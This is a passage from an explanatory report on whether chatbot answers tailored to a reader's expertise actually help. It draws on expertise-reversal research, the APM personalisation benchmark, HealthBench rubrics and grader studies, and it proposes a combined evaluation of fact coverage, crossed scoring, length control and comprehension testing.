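The paper gives no significance test for these scores, and the differences come from only a few answers. Each set has eight questions, so one more correct answer raises a person's score by at least 12.5 points. The novices' gain of 6.8 points therefore amounts to fewer than three extra correct answers among all five of them, and the experts' gain to fewer than two among all four. The score also depends on which questions people chose to ask about, which could differ between the two sets.

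Novices rated the personalised assistant as a worse fit for their level than the ordinary one (3.00 against 3.60 out of 5), even though they scored slightly higher with it. Experts rated the personalised assistant as the better fit (3.00 against 2.25). The researchers suspect that the longer answers it gave novices were a burden under time pressure. It was also slower to respond.

In a later test, four of the novices compared pairs of answers with no time limit. They preferred the personalised answer in 11 or 12 of only 14 comparisons (79% or 86%), depending on whether they were judging helpfulness, relevance, clarity or fit. If the reversal is real, the right amount of explanation depends on how much time a novice has as well as on what they know.

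The researchers acknowledge that they had too few people at each level to draw firm conclusions and that nearly all the participants were engineers. They also point out that people in the same role may know very different things, so some participants may have received answers for the wrong level.

### The expertise reversal effect

Guidance that helps novices can hinder experts. This expertise reversal effect is a stronger reason to think that the two groups need different content. Kalyuga (2007), in *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction*, attributes the effect to the limits of working memory, which can handle only a few new pieces of information at a time.

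Novices who get no guidance have to search for a solution by trial and error, which takes up so much working memory that they learn little. Guidance substitutes for the knowledge they lack, so they don't have to search. Experts already have that knowledge in long-term memory. If they also receive guidance, they have to match it against what they know, which uses working memory for no benefit.

In one experiment, Kalyuga and colleagues gave inexperienced mechanical apprentices either worked examples to study or problems to solve. Those who studied the examples did better on later tests and found the work less demanding. Once apprentices had more experience, they learned better by solving problems than by studying examples.

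*Levels of Expertise and Instructional Design* (1998) describes three experiments that bear more directly on what an answer should include. Among learners studying technical diagrams, the less expert did best when explanatory text was part of the diagram, and the more expert did best with the text removed. This resembles the choice of whether to define a term for an expert.

The effect holds across many studies. *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, an article from the teacher-conference organiser Learning & the Brain, describes a 2025 meta-analysis in which Tetzlaff and colleagues combined 176 results from 60 studies. With more support, learners with little prior knowledge did 0.505 standard deviations better, and learners with a lot of prior knowledge did 0.428 worse. If scores follow a bell curve, the average novice with more support would beat about 69% of novices with less, while the average advanced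 learner with more support would beat only about 33% of their peers with less. The effect was strongest in higher education and weaker in languages and the humanities.

These results support Cao and Huang's advice to leave the foundations out of an expert's answer, but they may not apply to chatbots. A lesson aims to teach students a skill to use later, whereas many people who ask a chatbot a question only want the answer. Readers can also skip a paragraph they don't need more easily than students can skip part of a lesson. That may be why experts in the laptop-shopping study by Schott and colleagues didn't seem to mind an added sentence of explanation.

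"Expert" also has a narrower meaning in this research. Kalyuga uses it for anyone who can do a specific type of task fluently, so even a preschool child could be an expert at some kinds of paper folding. A learner who has practised one kind of problem knows exactly what the next lesson will cover. But a pulmonologist who asks about quitting smoking may know all but one or two of the relevant facts, and a chatbot can't tell which ones are missing.

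The experiments tested guidance in the form of explanations and worked solutions. Leaving out a definition that an expert knows is consistent with their findings, but leaving out a safety warning or a treatment option is not, because such facts affect decisions as well as learning. Including a minimum set of facts in every answer is compatible with the expertise reversal effect as long as the set is short.

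The theory also suggests why intermediate users are hard to serve. Kalyuga argues that intermediate learners need guidance only on the parts of the material that are unfamiliar to them. A label such as "intermediate" doesn't identify those parts. Intermediate users were the only group whose exam scores fell with the personalised assistant, and they gained least in Park and colleagues' follow-up when the answers were tailored to their reported level. Both studies had few participants, so this pattern could easily be a coincidence.

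### Classroom studies from 2026

No trial published in 2026 seems to have given people answers tailored to different levels of expertise and then tested their comprehension or decisions. Two studies of students come close, and both used tests instead of ratings.

Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight*, an interview with the researchers Hamsa Bastani and Angel Tsai-Hsuan Chung, reports that students who received AI-personalised sequences of practice problems scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on an exam than students who followed the standard curriculum. The students with personalised sequences had no extra teaching time. Style is unlikely to explain the gain, because the students worked on different sequences of problems. The result supports adapting content to the learner, but choosing someone's next exercise is a different task from deciding which facts to include in an answer.

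The second, *Exploring the Value of Diverse LLM Explanations in Introductory Programming* (2026), gave some students a generic explanation of a programming concept and others a set of diverse explanations, none of them tailored to a student's level. All groups scored above 87% on multiple-choice questions, with no significant difference between them, but students with diverse explanations did 7.74% better on open-ended questions. The multiple-choice questions may have been too easy to show a difference, and an easy quiz could hide a real benefit in a trial of tailored answers too.

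## How can an evaluation separate better help from a judge's taste?

A judge may give a tailored answer a high score because the answer suits its reader or because it has features that the judge scores highly in any text. Comparing scores across readers can separate these two explanations, which a single score can't do.

### Scoring every answer for both readers

Crossed scoring starts with two answers to the same question, one written for a beginner and one for an expert. The judge scores each answer twice, once as if a beginner had asked and once as if an expert had. It never learns which reader the writer had in mind. Here are some invented scores out of ten:

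| Answer | Scored for a beginner | Scored for an expert | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written for a beginner | 8.0 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| Written for an expert | 7.5 | 8.5 | 8.0 |

An ordinary evaluation would collect only the two scores where the answer matches the reader, 8.0 and 8.5. The other two scores show that the expert's answer averages 1.0 higher whoever the reader is. This advantage can't come from tailoring, so it must reflect either the judge's taste or the answer's general quality.

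We measure tailoring by comparing matched pairs of answers and readers with mismatched ones. The matched pairs average (8.0 + 8.5) ÷ 2 = 8.25, and the mismatched pairs average (7.5 + 6.0) ÷ 2 = 6.75. The difference of 1.5 measures how well the answers fit their readers.

A judge's taste doesn't affect the fit if it applies equally to both readers. Suppose the judge adds one point to any text with technical terms. Without that point, the expert's answer would score 6.5 and 7.5. The matched average would fall to 7.75 and the mismatched average to 6.25, so the fit would still be 1.5. The bonus cancels exactly only if the judge adds the same amount for both readers, which may not happen near the top of the scale, where there is little room to add points.

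If a model ignores the reader's expertise and gives both readers the same text, the matched and mismatched pairs contain the same scores, so crossed scoring gives a fit of zero.

But a fit of 1.5 may still reflect the judge's stereotype of beginners. Suppose the judge treats drug names as confusing for beginners. It then scores an answer about quitting smoking higher for a beginner and lower for an expert if the answer leaves out varenicline. The fit rises, although a beginner who needs to know about the drug is worse off. This bias doesn't cancel out, because it differs between the two readers. If the model that wrote the answers has the same stereotype, the fit rises further.

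### A benchmark with random preferences

*APM*, the source of the fake-personalisation experiment, removes stereotypes by making them useless. Its full name is Arbitrary Preference Mapping, because chance decides which kind of user likes which kind of answer. The benchmark works in five steps:

1. Each simulated user has a list of traits, a, covering ten features of how people write, such as "anxious", "verbose" and "tech-savvy". A trait is +1 if the user shows it, −1 if they show the opposite and 0 if it plays no part. In the main tests, only one trait per user is active.
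2. A random table of numbers, C, links the traits to ten features of answers, which the researchers call principles. These include "persuasive", "casual" and "assumes no prior knowledge". By default, C pairs each trait with one principle and gives the pair a random plus or minus sign.
3. Multiplying the two gives the user's preferences, p = Ca. If C pairs "tech-savvy" with "assumes no prior knowledge" and a plus sign, tech-savvy users want everything explained. With a minus sign, they want the opposite.
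4. A language model rewrites ordinary prompts in the user's style. The system under test sees two of these prompts and a new question, but neither a nor C. It can learn the links only from feedback on its answers to 4,000 other simulated users.
5. A judge scores the answer y from 1 to 10 on each principle. The reward is the sum of each preference times the judge's score for that principle:

r = p₁J₁(y) + p₂J₂(y) + … + p₁₀J₁₀(y)

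The judge rates only how strongly an answer shows a principle. Whether that is good or bad for this user depends on p, which the judge never sees.

### Why an answer that ignores the user earns nothing

The researchers prove that an unpersonalised answer has an expected reward of zero, however biased the judge is. The proof assumes that every entry of C averages zero over the random draws and that C is independent of the user, the prompt and the answer.

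Let y₀ be an answer from a model that ignores the user's history. Each preference pⱼ is the sum of the products Cⱼᵢaᵢ over all traits i, so the reward is

r = Σⱼ Σᵢ Cⱼᵢ aᵢ Jⱼ(y₀)

The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. Because C is independent of everything else in each term, its expected value can be separated from the rest:

E[r] = Σⱼ Σᵢ E[Cⱼᵢ] × E[aᵢ Jⱼ(y₀)]

Every E[Cⱼᵢ] is zero, so the sum is zero. The proof needs no assumptions about the judge's scores Jⱼ. It also keeps aᵢ and Jⱼ(y₀) together, so it still holds when the answer picks up some of the user's style from the prompt.

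A judge might give every answer 9 out of 10 for "assumes no prior knowledge", even a page of jargon. If the user is randomly chosen to want this feature half the time and dislike it the other half, the rewards of +9 and −9 average zero. In a benchmark where beginners always want it, the same judge would give +9 to every answer written for them. Models would benefit without knowing anything about the user, since the ordinary chatbot answers that the researchers scored already averaged 7.2 out of 10 on this principle.

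A system that has learned the user's preference can average above zero. Suppose it explains everything to users who want that, scoring 8, and writes densely for those who don't, scoring 3. Its average reward is (8 − 3) ÷ 2 = 2.5. If the judge inflates both scores by a point, the average is still (9 − 4) ÷ 2 = 2.5. But with the judge that always gives 9, this system would also average zero. A bad judge can therefore hide real personalisation, but on average it can't make a system look personalised when it isn't.

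The result holds over many random draws, but a single draw can favour a model by luck, so the researchers averaged over ten. They also proved that, under a slightly stronger symmetry condition, one unpersonalised answer beats another exactly half the time if ties count as half a win.

The method also works on answers that only pretend to know the user. For each answer and principle, the researchers tossed a coin to decide whether to keep the judge's score or subtract it from 11. Answers written without information about the user should then average 5.5. The pretending answers, which the judge had given 8.89 for personalisation, averaged 5.42, and ordinary answers averaged 5.52.

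### What the benchmark found

Routing was the most successful method. A small classifier reads the user's earlier prompts, predicts one preference and turns it into an instruction such as "be persuasive". Retrieval with summaries finds three training users with a similar style and adds a summary of their preferences to the prompt. The table shows how many points each method gained over unpersonalised answers when users had one active trait. The last column gives the change in Qwen's accuracy on TruthfulQA, the questions about common misconceptions.

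| Method | Gain, Llama 3.1 8B | Gain, Qwen3.5-27B | TruthfulQA, Qwen (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | +0.65 | +1.11 | −10.5 |
| Retrieval with summaries | −0.02 | +0.26 | −6.4 |
| Retrieval with example answers | +0.01 | +0.22 | −4.2 |
| True preference given to the model | +1.00 | +1.93 | −6.2 |

With one active trait, a gain of 1.11 means answers moved about one point in the preferred direction on the ten-point scale. For every user who got a worse answer from routing, 1.79 got a better one. Routing's gain rose to 1.50 when the classifier read four earlier prompts instead of two, so part of the difficulty is inferring a preference from so little text.

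The loss of accuracy matters at least as much for tailoring. A style instruction made Qwen's answers to factual questions less accurate, even when the instruction matched the user's true preference. The researchers write that personalising style, unlike personalising content, doesn't directly affect the information users receive, but this result is another reason to check an answer's substance after adapting its style.

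The benchmark's users are synthetic, with prompts written by a model and preferences set by a formula. It covers only stylistic features that the researchers chose in advance. Because the preferences are random, they also lack the link to expertise that tailoring depends on. Real beginners need more terms explained than experts do, but a tech-savvy user in this benchmark is as likely to want the basics as to dislike them. A high score therefore shows that a system learned from evidence about its users. To find out what real beginners need, we have to ask people who know the subject or test beginners.

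### Rubrics written by specialists

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, takes the first of these routes. It contains 5,000 conversations, and physicians wrote a separate rubric for each, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025). The 262 physicians who took part had practised in 60 countries. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports 48,562 criteria, almost ten per conversation. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a language model generated most of the conversations from situations that physicians had listed.

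Each criterion carries points, which can be negative. The score for a conversation is the number of points earned divided by the number of positive points available. An invented rubric for a beginner's question about mixing bleach and vinegar might look like this:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Tells the user not to mix them | +7 |
| Says that the gas can damage the lungs | +5 |
| Uses everyday words | +3 |
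| Uses an unexplained chemical term | −6 |

A plain "No, never mix them" would earn 10 of 15 points, or 0.67. A technical answer that also warned about the lungs would earn 7 + 5 − 6 = 6 points, or 0.40. The rubric has separate criteria for substance and style, but because their points are added together, one can make up for the other, and here the answer without the warning scores higher. Researchers can avoid this by reporting substance and style scores separately.

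HealthBench's theme of expertise-tailored communication suits this kind of rubric. A physician who has read the conversation can decide what the user needs, so the judge only has to check whether an answer meets each criterion, not infer those needs from a label such as "layperson". But each rubric is written for one conversation, so crossed scoring would need a second rubric for the same question from a user with a different level of expertise.

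### How OpenAI checked its model grader

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) describes the data OpenAI used to check its grader, GPT-4.1. In this data, 186 physicians made 60,896 judgements about whether an answer met a criterion, usually with two physicians per case.

The measure of agreement was macro F1. As *ClinConsensus* explains, it takes the physicians' decisions as correct, calculates one F1 score for "met" and another for "not met", and averages the two with equal weight. F1 combines precision and recall, as in the evaluator of Salemi and colleagues. The equal weighting matters because physicians chose "met" 77% of the time. A grader that always answered "met" would be right in 77% of cases, but its macro F1 would be only 0.44, the average of about 0.87 for "met" and zero for "not met".

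GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 for agreement with physicians. Physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73 for agreement with one another, depending on the theme, so the model agreed with them about as well as they agreed among themselves. Physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Some of this disagreement seems avoidable, because Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians split on 28.0% of cases where the conversation was ambiguous or lacked information, but on 13.4% of cases where the only uncertainty was medical. An unclear level of expertise is one kind of missing information, but Borgohain and Mariathas did not test it separately.

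The check covered only 34 general criteria that several physicians had approved, such as whether an answer refers an emergency to urgent care, while most HealthBench criteria apply to a single conversation. *MeditronFO* (2026) found that another grader, Gemma 4 31B, matched physicians on the general criteria with a macro F1 of 0.698, compared with 0.672 for the physicians. But it was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on the conversation-specific criteria. A grader that agrees with physicians on the 34 criteria may therefore not agree with them on the rest, which are most likely to describe what a particular reader needs.

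### Errors that no criterion covers

A grader can apply a rubric correctly and still miss a serious mistake. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model insert one error into each of a set of answers to medical questions, then scored both versions with the same rubric. In one example, a dose a hundred times too high left the score unchanged. Twelve clinical reviewers checked a sample of 117 pairs and judged in 80.3% of their reviews that the error could change the diagnosis or treatment.

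The researchers then calculated how often the original answer scored higher than the damaged one, counting a tie as half. Random scoring would give 0.5, and a perfect evaluation would give 1. HealthBench's rubrics reached only 0.599, and ties were the most common result. Rubrics worked best when a criterion named the fact that the error had changed, but rubric writers can't do this for every possible error. Wrong doses were among the errors the rubrics detected least often.

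This weakness affects tailored answers because a model that simplifies an answer for a beginner may change a number, and the rubric may give both versions the same score. Checking each claim against sources found on the web can help. Farrow and colleagues tried this on 380 pairs that the rubrics had scored equally. The check picked out the inserted error as a separate claim in 88.7% of pairs and found no support for 87.5% of those errors, so it caught a little over three-quarters of them all. But it also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers. Some of these may have been real mistakes, since nobody had verified the originals, but a person would have to review many flags.

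### The later edition and length control

Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, report that HealthBench Professional, a later edition OpenAI published in 2026, contains 525 cases selected from 15,079 conversations with clinicians. Answers written by physicians scored 0.437, GPT-5.4 scored 0.481 and OpenAI's ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 0.590. Scores still depend on the grader. Their own system scored 0.627 with GPT-5.4 as the grader and 0.659 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a difference almost as large as the gap between its lower score and that of ChatGPT for Clinicians.

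The new edition is better at separating current models. *InclusionMed* (2026), a comparison of medical benchmarks, dropped the original HealthBench because it distinguished too little between eight recent models, but kept the Professional edition. It also reported separate scores for different kinds of criteria. Among ten leading models, the median pass rate was 78.0% for communication and 72.4% for medical accuracy. Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra differed by less than two points on accuracy and about three on communication, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was about nine points behind Astra on accuracy and 27 on communication. A single total would not show how much of that model's deficit is in communication.

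The later edition is narrower for testing tailoring, though. All its users are clinicians, so it can't show whether a model adapts to laypeople. It also has only about two criteria per case. *Position* (2026) sorted all 1,135 criteria and found that 150 concerned matters such as formatting or asking for context. Official guidelines supported 881 of the other 985. With so few criteria per case, the rubrics detected inserted errors hardly better than chance in tests by Farrow and colleagues.

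According to *InclusionMed*, HealthBench Professional adjusts each answer's score for length before averaging. A longer answer has more chances to meet positive criteria, so without the adjustment a model could raise its score by adding material the user didn't need.

A researcher can estimate how much a judge favors length by padding some answers without adding facts. Suppose the judge gives 0.2 points more for every 100 words of padding. If an answer written for an expert is 300 words longer than the generic one, the researcher would subtract 0.6 points from its score. Crossed scoring already cancels a preference for length that is the same for both readers, but it doesn't cancel a judge's assumption that experts want long answers. A simple way to check for that assumption is to ask the model for versions of similar length.

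Length control can also lower scores for useful content. If a beginner's answer is longer because it explains two terms the reader doesn't know, a penalty for every extra word counts those explanations against it. Researchers should therefore report scores with and without the length adjustment, along with the number of facts in each answer.

### Rubrics learned from a user's own texts

Physicians can't write a new rubric for every chatbot user. In *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation*, Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) train a model to write each user's rubric from texts the user has written.

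The model first reads some of the user's past texts and proposes criteria, each about a single feature of style, structure or meaning. A filter then tests each criterion against those texts and, at the strictest setting, keeps only criteria that all of them meet, which removes habits that appeared just once. But almost anyone's writing would meet a criterion such as "uses complete sentences", so further training rewards the model for rubrics that score the user's real text above imitations by personalised language models. An answer's final score is the share of criteria it meets.

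These rubrics can reflect individual differences that a label such as "expert" doesn't capture. Two pulmonologists might get different rubrics because one writes in clipped notes and the other in long explanations. Qiu and colleagues report that the rubrics reliably identify text that fits a user and also work for new users and tasks.

Learning from a user's own writing, however, has a serious drawback for tailoring answers to expertise. People who ask a chatbot a question want an answer they couldn't have written themselves. A beginner's old messages show how they write but are poor evidence of which explanations they would understand. An answer could match a beginner's style perfectly and still repeat a beginner's misconceptions.

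A learned rubric also describes what a user tends to do or like, whereas a physician's rubric describes what the user ought to receive. Few people's writing habits would lead to the criterion "warns about chlorine". Even if it did appear, it would count no more than a criterion about greetings, because this method weights all criteria equally. An evaluation could combine the two kinds of rubric, with specialists deciding which facts an answer must contain and a learned rubric scoring the style of answers that contain them.

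### A combined test

Each of these methods misses some errors, so a practical test should combine several. It would start with a set of questions and two user descriptions that differ only in expertise. The model would answer each question several times with each description and several times with no description.

| Part of the test | What the researcher does | Error it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Fact coverage | Has specialists list the core facts, then uses claim matching to find them in each answer | A tailored answer omits or contradicts something that every reader needs |
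| Fake-personalisation control | Adds phrases such as "since you're new to this" to a generic answer and changes nothing else | The judge rewards an answer for sounding tailored |
| Crossed scoring | Has the judge score every answer for both readers | The judge prefers one kind of answer whoever the reader is |
| Length control | Compares versions of similar length, or adjusts for the effect of padding | The judge rewards an answer for being longer |
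| Comprehension test | Gives beginners and experts one of the two versions at random, then asks questions about the content | Writer and judge share a mistaken idea of what readers need |

The fake-personalisation control works best with crossed scoring. The researcher makes two copies of one generic answer and adds phrases addressing a beginner to one and a specialist to the other, changing nothing else. Any fit between these copies and the readers must come from the added phrases. If that fit were 0.6 in the earlier example, such phrases alone could account for up to 40% of the total fit of 1.5.

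The comprehension test is the most expensive part, but no other part can replace it. Readers' ratings aren't enough. Participants in *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* felt more successful with the personalised assistant, but people can feel successful without having understood more. As in crossed scoring, some readers should get the version meant for the other group, or the test can't show whether two versions are necessary. Specialists should write the questions from the list of core facts before they see the answers. If the questions covered only facts that both versions contain, the test wouldn't detect any omissions.

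Suppose, again with invented numbers, that beginners answer 70% of the questions correctly after reading the beginner's version and 62% after reading the expert's. Experts answer 88% correctly after reading either. To detect the beginners' eight-point gain reliably, the researcher would need about 550 beginners per version if each answered one question, and fewer if each answered several. On comprehension alone, the result would favour the beginner's version for beginners and give no reason to write a separate one for experts.

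If the fact count then showed that the plain version contained only five of the eight core facts, the researcher should add the other three and test it again. The longer version might lose some of its advantage, but it would tell beginners everything they need to know.
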